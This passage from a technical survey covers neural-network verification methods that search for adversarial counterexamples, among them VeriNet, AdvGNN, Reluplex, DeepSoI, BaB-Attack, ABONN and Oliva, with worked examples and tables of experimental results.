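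Before the first split, the only constraints are the input ranges, so minimising the bound would add almost no computation. The minimiser is then the corner that Li and colleagues use to choose splits. VeriNet found nearly all its counterexamples before the first split, so it could have started gradient descent from this corner for nearly all of them.

VeriNet's starts also lack variety, since it makes only one per wrong label and has no random restarts. After a split, the solver may return the same input again. For ReLUs beyond the first layer, the split constraints leave a margin for relaxation error, so an input at which the bounds don't determine the ReLU's sign can satisfy the constraints of both parts. A search from the same input for the same label follows the same path and fails again. Random starts would avoid this and take little time compared with computing the bounds.

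### AdvGNN: relaxation information at every step

Jaeckle and Kumar, in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), use a relaxation to choose the direction of each step. Their attack, AdvGNN, replaces the gradient sign in PGD with a direction computed by a graph neural network, a type of network that passes information along the edges of a graph. The graph has one node for every neuron of the network under attack and uses that network's weights as its edges. Each node receives three kinds of information:

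- the gradient at the current input
- the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's value over the box
- values from the solution of a standard relaxation

A small network turns these into 32 numbers per node. One forward and one backward pass combine each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and the numbers at the input nodes then determine the direction. AdvGNN takes a step of size 0.01 in that direction, clips the result to the box and repeats.

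Jaeckle and Kumar trained AdvGNN on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images by running it for 40 steps from random starting points. The training rewarded low values of f at every step, with early steps counting more. They proved that AdvGNN can reproduce PGD exactly with suitable weights, so in principle it can learn to ignore the relaxation.

They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep, using only unsafe instances. They chose the box size for each image by binary search, looking for the smallest box in which a long PGD run still found a counterexample. Every attack then had 100 seconds per instance. The table shows the percentage of instances on which each attack failed, averaged over three runs.

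| Attack | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.0% | 75.4% | 80.5% |
| MI-FGSM+ | 27.1% | 20.5% | 47.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.2% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| AdvGNN | 9.4% | 18.5% | 43.2% |

MI-FGSM+ adds random restarts and tuned settings to the momentum attack by Dong and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to find the smallest change that alters a label, but here it stopped at the first counterexample inside the box.

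The choice of boxes puts PGD at a disadvantage, because they are close to the smallest in which a much longer PGD run succeeded. An attack that can find counterexamples in smaller boxes has an easier task. The comparison with MI-FGSM+ is therefore more informative. AdvGNN failed on about a third as many instances as MI-FGSM+ on the Base network, which it was trained on. Its lead was only 2 percentage points on the Wide network, which it had not seen, and about 5 points on the Deep network, after 15 minutes of extra training on it. When Jaeckle and Kumar enlarged every box slightly and cut the time limit to 20 seconds, AdvGNN again did best on all three networks.

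These results are also evidence that momentum helps find rare counterexamples, which the original experiments by Dong and colleagues could not show. PGD and MI-FGSM+ both used random restarts and 100 steps of size 0.1, so they differ mainly in momentum. The failure rate on the Base network was 83% with PGD and 27% with MI-FGSM+.

It is less clear how much the relaxation contributes. The main experiments don't include a version of AdvGNN trained without the relaxation values or the neuron bounds, so AdvGNN's lead could come from learning better directions from the gradient and the network's weights alone.

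### Later work

VeriNet kept its gradient search as it developed. The team's description in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists it, along with support for more types of layer. De Palma and colleagues use the same idea when they start gradient attacks from bound-propagation corners.

Other verifiers use spurious solutions only to improve the relaxation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) runs the network on the input found by the linear program and, if the solution is spurious, lists the unstable ReLUs whose relaxed values violate v = max(z, 0). Making any one of these ReLUs exact rules out that solution. VeriNet is not among the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition. None of the descriptions reprinted by Ladner and colleagues mentions a learned attack like AdvGNN or a gradient search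 that starts from a relaxation solution.

Jaeckle and Kumar left the use of AdvGNN inside a complete verifier to future work. In *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle (2022) developed the approach in two other directions, with an attack that learns from failed runs to narrow the region searched after each restart, and a graph neural network that computes lower bounds for branch and bound.

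## Repairing the relaxation solution one ReLU at a time: Reluplex and the sum of infeasibilities

VeriNet keeps only the input part of a spurious solution and improves it by gradient descent. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the collision-avoidance networks, works on the whole solution, including the neurons' values. A spurious solution breaks the equation v = max(z, 0) at one or more ReLUs. Reluplex repairs these ReLUs one at a time, and if it reaches values that satisfy every equation, their input part is a counterexample.

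### The repair loop

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, an input z and an output v, and allows them to violate v = max(0, z) during the search. The linear constraints are the input ranges, the weighted sums between layers, a range for each variable and the requirement that the property fails.

1. Satisfy the linear constraints with the simplex method, even if this breaks some ReLU equations. If no values satisfy them, the subproblem contains no counterexample.
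2. If every ReLU equation also holds, report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a broken ReLU and repair it. Either set v to max(z, 0) or, if v is not negative, set z to v. This may break some linear constraints.
4. Return to step 1, unless the same ReLU has already needed five repairs. In that case, split on that ReLU.

Bunel and colleagues trace Reluplex's first steps on the running example, y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with the safety property y > −5. Reluplex therefore looks for values with y ≤ −5, starting with every variable at 0.

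| Step | x₁, x₂ | First ReLU: input, output | Second ReLU: input, output | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Fix linear constraints | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | −5 |
| Repair the second ReLU | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 4 | −5 |
| Fix linear constraints | −2, −2 | −4, 1 | 4, 4 | −5 |

The first linear step reaches y = −5 by raising the outputs of the two ReLUs to 1 and 4, although both their inputs are 0. Reluplex then repairs the second ReLU by raising its input to 4. This breaks the equation that sets this input to −x₁ − x₂, so the next linear step moves x to (−2, −2). One round of repair has moved x from a point where f is highest to its true minimum.

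The published table ends there, with the first ReLU still broken. Further repairs must fail because the property is true. If Reluplex lowers the first output from 1 to 0, then y = −4, and the next linear step has to raise the output again. Eventually Reluplex splits on this ReLU and finds no counterexample in either case. If the first ReLU is off, the second would have to output at least 5, but its limit is 4. If the first is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the second outputs 0 and the first would have to output at least 5, which is also above its limit.

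The split is necessary only because Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than the triangle, with the horizontal bound v ≤ u in place of the sloping upper side. The triangle gives y ≥ −4, so the first linear step would have found no solution, which would have proved the property.

With the unsafe property y > −3, the loop can succeed without a split. Suppose Reluplex looks for y ≤ −3.5 and the first linear step raises only the second ReLU's output, to 3.5. The repair raises this ReLU's input to 3.5, and the next linear step moves x to (−2, −1.5). The first ReLU now has input −3.5 and output 0, so every equation holds, and x is a counterexample with f = −0.5.

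### Repair as an upper-bound search

Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound for yes/no questions. Step 1 serves as the lower bound, because a contradiction among the linear constraints proves that f stays above 0 in the subproblem. The repairs serve as the upper bound. Since f ≤ 0 is one of the linear constraints, values that satisfy all the constraints come from an allowed input with f ≤ 0, and the search can stop. A failed repair produces no upper bound, but a positive upper bound would not help answer a yes/no question.

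Bunel and colleagues found no such search in Planet, the verifier by Ehlers. Planet solves linear programs that minimise the sum of the ReLU outputs, which pushes the solution towards satisfying the ReLU equations. It then saves the combination of on/off choices for the ReLUs that satisfy their equations, to avoid solving another linear program for that combination later. But it doesn't repair the remaining ReLUs or run the network on the input.

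Reluplex did better than general-purpose solvers at finding counterexamples. Katz and colleagues compared them on eight simple unsafe queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest, and the four other solvers each solved at most two.

Repair was much less effective on harder properties. One property was false for 35 of the collision-avoidance networks, and finding a counterexample took an average of 39 minutes and about 8,100 splits per network.

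### The sum of infeasibilities

A Reluplex repair can break linear constraints, and fixing those can undo the repair. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, point out that this cycle may continue until the verifier splits. Their procedure, DeepSoI, avoids the cycle by searching only the relaxation's solutions for one that also satisfies the ReLU equations.

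They define the error of one ReLU as

E = min(v − z, v).

The first term is the error if the ReLU should be on, and the second is the error if it should be off. Inside the triangle, neither term can be negative, and E is the vertical distance between the point (z, v) and the graph of the ReLU. E is 0 exactly when v = max(z, 0). The sum of infeasibilities is the total of E over all ReLUs.

DeepSoI minimises this total over the triangle relaxation, with f ≤ 0 as an extra constraint. If the total is 0, every ReLU equation holds, so the real network also has f ≤ 0 at that input. Conversely, any input where the real network has f ≤ 0 gives a solution with a total of 0.

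Planet minimises the sum of the outputs, which is a less accurate guide. This sum equals the total error plus the sum of the correct outputs, max(z, 0), so minimising it also favours solutions where the ReLUs have small inputs. In the running example with the constraint y ≤ −3.5, the relaxation allows the input (0, 0) with both outputs at 1.75. The outputs add up to 3.5 both there and at the counterexample (−2, −1.5), but the total error is 3.5 at (0, 0) and 0 at the counterexample.

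A linear program cannot minimise the total error directly, because the minimum of two linear terms is not linear. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU in advance, which Wu and colleagues call a phase pattern. The sum of the chosen terms is linear and never less than the total error. If a linear program brings this sum to 0, the total error is also 0, and the input is a counterexample.

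A phase pattern changes the objective of the linear program but not its constraints, so it does not force any ReLU to be on or off. If the relaxation has a solution, the program is therefore solvable for every phase pattern, and the solver can start from its previous solution.

With n unstable ReLUs, there are 2^n patterns. DeepSoI searches them with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which Webb and colleagues used to move inputs.

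1. Solve the relaxation with the constraint f ≤ 0. If there is no solution, the subproblem is safe. If the solution satisfies every ReLU equation, report a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, build the first phase pattern from the signs of the ReLU inputs in this solution, and minimise its cost.
3. If the cost is 0, report a counterexample.
4. Choose a ReLU at random, switch it to its other term and minimise the new cost.
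5. Accept the change if the cost does not rise. If it rises by Δ, accept with probability exp(−βΔ). Wu and colleagues used β = 10, so a rise of 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance.
6. Return to step 3. After T rejections, give up and split on a ReLU. The main experiments used T = 2.

In the running example, suppose that step 1 returns (0, 0) with both outputs at 1.75. Both ReLU inputs are 0, which counts as on. With s = x₁ + x₂ and outputs a and b, the first cost is

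(a − s) + (b + s) = a + b,

and its minimum is 3.5. Switching the first ReLU to its other term gives a + b + s. The minimum of this cost is 0, which the linear program reaches only when s is between −4 and −3.5, and all of those inputs are counterexamples. Switching the second ReLU leads to counterexamples at the opposite corner. A single switch is therefore enough, although gradient descent from (0, 0) would never move.

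Occasionally accepting a higher cost lets the search leave a local minimum. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of trying any given pattern approaches 1 as the search continues, but they don't bound how long this takes. DeepSoI allows only two rejections, so it usually tries a tiny fraction of the patterns before the verifier splits.

The search also helps the verifier choose which ReLU to split on. Whenever DeepSoI switches a ReLU, it records how much the cost changes and keeps a running average for that ReLU. The verifier splits on the ReLU with the highest average. Near the top of the search tree there is too little data, so the verifier uses a fixed order.

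### Results on safe and unsafe instances

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI in Marabou, a verifier that began as a new implementation of Reluplex. They used 990 instances from 11 networks that classify digits, small photographs and traffic signs or help steer an aircraft on a taxiway. The networks have between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs, and they allowed each instance up to one hour of processor time.

| Procedure for each subproblem | Choice of split | Instances solved |
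|---|---|---|
| Reluplex repair | Not stated | 263 |
| One linear program | Estimated number of tightened bounds | 463 |
| DeepSoI | Estimated number of tightened bounds | 711 |
| DeepSoI, with greedy search | Recorded effect on the cost | 721 |
| DeepSoI | Recorded effect on the cost | 730 |

An exact solver that encodes each ReLU with a 0/1 variable solved 673 instances. The programs in the second and third rows are the most directly comparable, because they started from the same bounds and chose splits by the same rule. Of these two, DeepSoI solved 248 more instances. The greedy version, which moves to a pattern with lower error if there is one and to a random neighbour otherwise, did almost as well as Metropolis–Hastings. The improvement therefore comes mainly from minimising the error rather than from how the search chooses its next pattern.

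But the baseline is weak at finding counterexamples. In the published pseudocode, it reports one only if the linear program's solution satisfies every ReLU equation. BaBSR runs the network on the solution's input, so it can find a counterexample even when some of the relaxed values are wrong. In the running example, an input with s = 3.6 violates y > −3, but the relaxation allows a = 3.8 for that input instead of the correct 3.6. Running the network at each linear program's solution might have found some of the 248 without any search over phase patterns.

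Most of the benefit seems to be on unsafe instances. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of DeepSoI in parallel and compared them with ERAN, another complete verifier, on two threads. DeepSoI and ERAN both solved most of the safe instances quickly, and each solved a few that the other did not, but DeepSoI solved many more of the unsafe instances. ERAN solved more instances when the time limit was under 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer on each subproblem before splitting.

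Another experiment varied the number of rejections allowed before a split. It used 180 instances from one digit classifier and 180 from one taxiway network, with a fixed order of splits.

| Rejections allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instances solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| Safe instances solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Mean time on safe instances (s) | 98 | 129 | 84 | 108 | 137 | 188 |
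| Mean subproblems on safe instances | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

A longer search found 15 more counterexamples, while the number of safe instances solved hardly changed. On the safe instances that every setting solved, allowing three rejections instead of one halved the mean number of subproblems and also reduced the mean time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Marabou's own simplex solver, which derives tighter bounds as it runs and can reuse them later. With six rejections, the extra time outweighed this benefit.

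Wu and colleagues also checked whether a gradient attack could have found the same counterexamples. For 40 images on each of three MNIST networks, they ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and used binary search to find the smallest pixel change at which it succeeded. They then used their verifier to look for counterexamples within smaller and smaller boxes. The verifier found a smaller change than AutoAttack in 53.3% of the 120 cases, with a median reduction of 22% and a maximum of 58%.

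The verifier can therefore find some counterexamples that AutoAttack misses. It had up to 30 minutes and could split the problem, so the improvement is not due to DeepSoI alone. The result also depends on the attack. The verifier improved on the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches directly for the smallest successful change, in 85.2% of cases, but the median reduction was only 6% and the maximum 14%.

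*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default procedure. Because the search is random, Marabou can run several copies on the same problem with different seeds. The new version was at least twice as fast as an early one on 428 of 745 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. These figures also reflect other changes, such as a simplex solver that takes less than half the time.

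### Making broken ReLUs exact

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* describes a verifier that uses the same errors to decide where the relaxation needs to be exact. For each unstable ReLU, it computes the residual |v − max(z, 0)|, which equals E inside the triangle. The ReLUs with non-zero residuals form the violation set. The verifier then works as follows.

1. Look for a solution of the relaxation that violates the property. If there is none, the subproblem is safe.
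2. Run the network on the input part of the solution. If the property fails, report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose at least one ReLU from the violation set and replace its triangle with the exact equation.
4. Solve the new problem and return to step 2, or stop if there is no solution.

An exact ReLU is either on or off, so linear programming alone can no longer solve the problem. The verifier calls a solver that can consider both cases, and keeps the triangle relaxation for the other ReLUs.

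The paper proves that each round rules out the current spurious solution. It also proves that the verifier can stop as soon as a partly exact problem has no solution, because making more ReLUs exact can only remove solutions. If the solver always finishes, the number of rounds is at most the number of unstable ReLUs.

The running example can need two rounds, which is the maximum. At (0, 0) with both outputs at 1.75, the violation set contains both ReLUs. If the verifier makes the first one exact, the solver may return an input with s = 3 and outputs 3 and 0.5. Only the second ReLU is now violated, but the network gives y = −3 at this input, which does not meet the requirement y ≤ −3.5. Once both ReLUs are exact, every remaining solution is a counterexample.

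The theorem also allows the loop to stop without an answer if a solution satisfies every ReLU equation but its input is not a counterexample. This cannot happen in exact arithmetic, because running the network on that input would give the same output as the solution, but rounding errors could cause it.

The limit on the number of rounds is a poor guide to running time, because with k exact ReLUs the solver may have to consider 2^k combinations, and by the last round the problem can be as hard as the original. The choice of ReLUs in step 3 therefore matters, but the proofs hold for any choice. The paper suggests the largest residual as one option, although a ReLU with a large residual may have little effect on f. Li and colleagues account for this in their splitting rule.

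The paper has no experiments and releases no software. It proposes a way to test the verifier on competition benchmarks and works through one example by hand, a safe property of a network with one input and two ReLUs. The relaxation proves that property immediately, so the example never uses a violation set.

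## Searching over activation patterns: BaB-Attack, ABONN and Oliva

DeepSoI searches for a counterexample inside one subproblem and splits it if the search fails. The verifier must then choose which subproblem to work on next. On an unsafe instance, this choice can determine whether it finds a counterexample after a few dozen subproblems or only in the last one. BaB-Attack, ABONN and Oliva change the order of the search to reach counterexamples sooner.

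### Why the usual order is slow

Bunel and colleagues always split the subproblem with the smallest lower bound. This order suits a search for f* because the global lower bound cannot rise until the verifier has dealt with that subproblem. If the verifier only has to decide whether the property holds, the order makes little difference on a safe instance, because every subproblem with a negative lower bound must eventually be split.

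On an unsafe instance this order is often slow. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that it usually produces a wide, shallow tree. Splitting tends to raise the lower bound, so the subproblems with the smallest bounds are those the verifier has split least. With some relaxations, a subproblem's bound can never be lower than its parent's. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines for each subproblem. But *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that with α,β-CROWN the bound fell in at most 3.4% of splits on each of five networks.

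Suppose that the first lower bound is −10 and every split raises it by 0.5 in both parts. The verifier then finishes each level of the tree before it starts the next, so it splits more than 500,000 subproblems before it reaches one at depth 19. A search that follows a single branch reaches that depth in 19 splits.

A branch that contains a counterexample eventually stands out by its low lower bound. If f = −1 at the counterexample, no subproblem that contains it can have a lower bound above −1, while the bounds elsewhere keep rising. But the verifier may have to raise all the other bounds to about −1 before it follows this branch to the end. If f* is just below 0, raising the other bounds to about f* takes nearly as much work as proving the rest of the box safe.

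Depth matters because the relaxation is guaranteed to be exact only when no unstable ReLUs remain. A verifier may find a counterexample much earlier by testing its relaxation solutions. VeriNet, which also takes gradient steps from these solutions, found nearly all of its counterexamples before the first split. Search order matters for instances where these early tests fail.

### How BaB-Attack searches

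BaB-Attack searches only for counterexamples, not for proofs of safety. It runs two searches in parallel. One runs on a GPU and works down from the top of the tree, while the other runs on CPUs and starts from complete activation patterns at the bottom. Both share a pool of near misses, which are allowed inputs where f is positive but small.

Zhang and colleagues first fill the pool using PGD with the diversified starts that Tashiro and colleagues introduced. The two searches then add the best inputs they find, and so does α,β-CROWN, which computes an upper bound for each subproblem. The pool has a fixed size and keeps the inputs with the lowest values of f, as long as their activation patterns differ.

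The search from the top is a beam search, which keeps only a limited number of subproblems at each stage and drops the rest.

1. Take K subproblems. At the start there is only one, the original problem.
2. In each one, choose D unstable ReLUs and create a subproblem for each of their 2^D on/off combinations. The experiments used D = 8, which gives 256.
3. Compute a lower bound ℓ for every new subproblem with α,β-CROWN, in one large batch.
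4. Discard the subproblems with positive bounds.
5. Draw K of the others at random, without replacement, and return to step 2.

In step 5, the probability of drawing subproblem i is

p_i = exp(−T·ℓ_i) / Σ exp(−T·ℓ_j),

where the sum runs over all subproblems with negative bounds. A lower bound therefore gives a subproblem a better chance. The constant T controls how strong this preference is, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that setting the preference is mild: a subproblem with a bound of −3 is only 1.22 times as likely to be drawn as one with a bound of −1.

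The beam search goes deep quickly. If the graphics processor can handle 4,096 subproblems at once, K is 16, and the search reaches depth 40 in five rounds after computing fewer than 17,000 bounds. A complete tree has about 10^12 subproblems at that depth. However, the search may drop the subproblem that contains the counterexample. Zhang and colleagues note that the search could become complete by going back to the dropped subproblems, but this would often take too much time and memory to be feasible.

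BaB-Attack passes promising subproblems to Gurobi before the beam search has fixed every ReLU. Each subproblem is written as a mixed-integer program with a 0/1 variable for each ReLU. The beam search has already set some of these variables, so the program is smaller than the original problem. The time limit for each program is between 30 seconds and 6 minutes, depending on the network.

### Diving and large neighbourhood search

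The programs can still be too large, so BaB-Attack uses the pool to fix more ReLUs. For each ReLU, let c be the share of near misses that put it in its majority state. If 9 of 10 near misses turn the ReLU on, c is 0.9. Diving adds a constraint that fixes the ReLU in its majority state whenever c is at least a threshold C. The idea is that a counterexample probably has the states that most near misses share.

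The search from the bottom of the tree uses the same statistics. It takes a near miss with a very low f and fixes the ReLUs in the states that this input produces. It then frees the ReLUs whose states vary enough across the pool that 1 − c is at least a second threshold, and uses Gurobi to find the best input under the remaining constraints. This is called large neighbourhood search because it covers every activation pattern that differs from the near miss only at the freed ReLUs. If the result is still not a counterexample, it may join the pool.

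Zhang and colleagues also considered running PGD from the near misses, much as VeriNet does from relaxation solutions. They found it didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised these inputs. Changing the activation pattern can take the search out of a local minimum that gradient steps cannot leave.

The running example shows how this depends on the pool. On the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1] with the property y > −3, PGD can get stuck at (1, 1), where f = 1, the first ReLU is on and the second is off. The counterexamples near (−2, −2) have the opposite pattern. If every near miss is close to (1, 1), diving fixes both ReLUs in the wrong states and excludes all the counterexamples. If the pool also contains (−1, −1), where f is also 1, the near misses differ in the states of both ReLUs. The large neighbourhood search then leaves both ReLUs free, so Gurobi can find the minimum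 at (−2, −2).

In the experiments C was 1, so diving fixed only the ReLUs on which the whole pool agreed. The second threshold was 0. Read literally, this frees every ReLU, because 1 − c is never negative, and leaves Gurobi with the original problem. Zhang and colleagues probably meant to free the ReLUs on which at least one near miss disagrees with the others. The search could then start from any near miss with the same result, because all of them have the same states at the ReLUs that stay fixed. The programs from the beam search fix these ReLUs and others, so each covers only part of the same region.

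### BaB-Attack on hard instances

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on instances that other methods had failed to settle. They started with all 10,000 test images for each of eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and ran AutoAttack and two forms of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. If every attack failed on an image, they tried to prove it safe with α,β-CROWN, and they counted it as hard if the proof failed too. Two of the networks had at most one hard image, so the comparison used the other six.

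The main baseline was Gurobi on the full mixed-integer program, with bounds from α,β-CROWN. Both methods had an hour per image and eight CPU cores, but BaB-Attack also used a GPU. The table shows how many counterexamples each method found, with the mean time per success in brackets.

| Network | Hard images | Gurobi | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
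| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack found 88 counterexamples in total, and Gurobi found 56. On every network except the smallest, BaB-Attack's mean time was 9 to 18 times shorter than Gurobi's, but each mean covers only the images on which that method succeeded, so the two means don't always cover the same images.

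Six further attacks did much worse on the same images. The best, Square, changes square patches of the image at random and doesn't use gradients. It found seven counterexamples, all on MNIST. AutoAttack with stronger settings found two, and MI-FGSM found none. But these attacks took at most 12 seconds on average, and MI-FGSM took 0.02 seconds for 20 steps, so the comparison doesn't show what they could find with several minutes each. More gradient search would still probably have found little, since 1,000 long PGD runs had already failed on each image.

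On the same six networks, the first three attacks, which take less compute, had already found counterexamples for 13,430 images, so BaB-Attack raised the total by less than 1%. It left 3,112 of the 3,200 hard images undecided, and nobody knows how many of them have counterexamples. For images where every method failed, BaB-Attack reached lower values of f than the PGD attacks and AutoAttack on the four networks for which the paper shows this comparison. These lower values are better upper bounds on f*, but they would help only a verifier that computes f* itself.

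Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, on the 20 hard images for network A that have known counterexamples and on all 616 hard images for network B.

| Version | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search from the top | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by lower bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Beam search and large neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
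| All three | 20 | 32 |

The large neighbourhood search made by far the biggest difference on network B, raising the number of successes from 6 to 31. With it enabled, diving added only one more. We would expect this from the thresholds if both methods fix the same ReLUs. The paper doesn't test the large neighbourhood search without the beam search, so the near misses and Gurobi might have been enough to find most of these counterexamples.

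BaB-Attack takes minutes where gradient attacks take seconds, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it only after faster attacks have failed. They designed it for networks that verifiers can handle, not large vision models. According to their conference slides, they have integrated it into α,β-CROWN.

### The score in ABONN and Oliva

ABONN and Oliva are complete verifiers that change only the order in which branch and bound explores subproblems. They never drop a subproblem without a proof, so with enough time they settle every instance. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABONN, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) followed with Oliva. The papers share some authors, and both verifiers use the same score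 to estimate how likely a subproblem is to contain a counterexample.

If a subproblem's lower bound ℓ is negative, both verifiers run the network on the input x̄ from the relaxation solution, as BaBSR does. The score depends on the result:

- If ℓ is positive, the subproblem is safe and its score is −∞.
- If x̄ is a counterexample, the score is +∞ and the search stops.
- If x̄ is spurious, the score is λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(ℓ/ℓ_min).

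Depth is the number of ReLUs the verifier has fixed in the subproblem, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The paper does not define ℓ_min, but it is presumably the lowest bound found so far, which keeps the second term between 0 and 1. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments.

The first term is included because a deep subproblem has fewer relaxed ReLUs, so if its bound is still negative, relaxation error is a less likely explanation. The second is included because a more negative bound means that the relaxation violates the property by more, so the real network may violate it too.

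With these definitions, however, depth barely affects the score. Oliva's smallest CIFAR-10 network has 3,172 ReLUs, so one more level adds 0.00016 to the score when λ = 0.5. A change of one percentage point in ℓ/ℓ_min has the same effect as about 32 levels. More than half of the trees in Oliva's experiments had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems, so differences in depth were probably too small to matter except in breaking ties. Always choosing the highest score is then nearly the same as choosing the lowest bound, which is what Bunel and colleagues did.

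### Monte Carlo tree search and simulated annealing

The greedy version of Oliva always splits the open subproblem with the highest score in the whole tree. To find it, Oliva gives each subproblem that it has already split the higher of its two children's scores. It then starts at the root and moves to the child with the higher score until it reaches a subproblem that it has not yet split. After splitting this subproblem, Oliva computes bounds for both parts, tests their candidates and updates the scores on the way back to the root.

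A greedy search can spend a long time in one part of the tree if the scores there are misleading. ABONN reduces this risk with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It moves down the tree in the same way, but at each step it chooses the child with the highest value of

score + c·√(2 ln n / m),

where n is the number of subproblems below and including the parent, and m is the same count for the child. The second term is large for a child that the search has neglected. Suppose that a parent's tree has 100 subproblems, 80 of them under one child and 19 under the other. With c = 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, the bonuses are 0.07 and 0.14. ABONN will therefore choose the neglected child unless its score is lower by more than 0.07.

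The other version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices at first and fewer as a temperature T falls. If the scores of two children differ by Δ, the search picks one at random with probability exp(−Δ/T) and otherwise takes the one with the higher score. The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 1% each time Oliva splits a subproblem. With Δ = 0.1, the lower-scoring child has a 45% chance of being picked at first, about 6% after 300 splits and almost none after 500. A child that the verifier has proved safe has a score of −∞, so the search never enters it.

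ABONN and Oliva test exactly one input per subproblem and don't refine it by gradient descent, so their upper bounds can improve only when they reach subproblems with better relaxation solutions.

### Results for ABONN and Oliva

Both papers use an ordinary branch-and-bound verifier as their main baseline. It uses the same relaxation, splitting rule and candidate test as the new methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of search order better than most experiments on these verifiers do. But the baseline takes subproblems in the order it created them, working through the tree level by level, so the results don't show that the new methods improve on taking the subproblem with the lowest bound first.

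Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The table gives the number of problems solved, whether by proof or by counterexample.

| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
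| CIFAR-10 Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

ABONN solved far more of the CIFAR-10 problems than the baseline but slightly fewer of the MNIST ones. Its largest speed-ups were 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. Another passage in the paper gives typical ranges of 1 to 5 times and 20 to 80 times, but the second range is inconsistent with a maximum of 24.7. The paper reports no medians. ABONN's mean times were 2.0 to 4.4 times shorter than the baseline's on the CIFAR-10 networks and slightly to moderately longer on the MNIST networks. These means seem to exclude timeouts, so each covers a different set of problems.

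Oliva's experiments used 690 problems on similar networks, with the same time limit. The last two columns compare the greedy version with the baseline.

| Network | Problems | Baseline | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing | Median speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 | 22.0 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 | 81.0 |
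| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 | 68.4 |

The largest speed-ups were 25 times on MNIST, with annealing, and 81 times on CIFAR-10, with the greedy search. The typical gain was much smaller. The greedy version's median speed-up over all networks was 2.2, and on MNIST it was hardly faster than the baseline. A minority of very large gains raised its mean to 7.3. On one MNIST problem, it took about 50 times as long as the baseline.

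Annealing didn't clearly improve on the greedy search. It solved 510 problems in total, compared with 539 for the greedy search, and most of its times in five repeated runs were between half and twice the greedy ones. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues also compared annealing with ABONN on 34 unsafe instances. On the harder ones, repeated runs with different random choices often found a counterexample where ABONN found none. In one case ABONN still failed when allowed to run past the limit. Repeated runs use several times the computation of a single run, so the larger budget partly explains this result.

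### Unsafe and safe instances

Changing the order should help only on unsafe instances, and the results mostly fit this. On unsafe instances that both Oliva and the baseline solved, Oliva's median speed-up was about 2.5 on the Base network and 3 on the Deep one. On safe instances, the two took about the same time. The overall median speed-up on the Base network is higher, at 6.93, probably because it also includes problems on which the baseline timed out.

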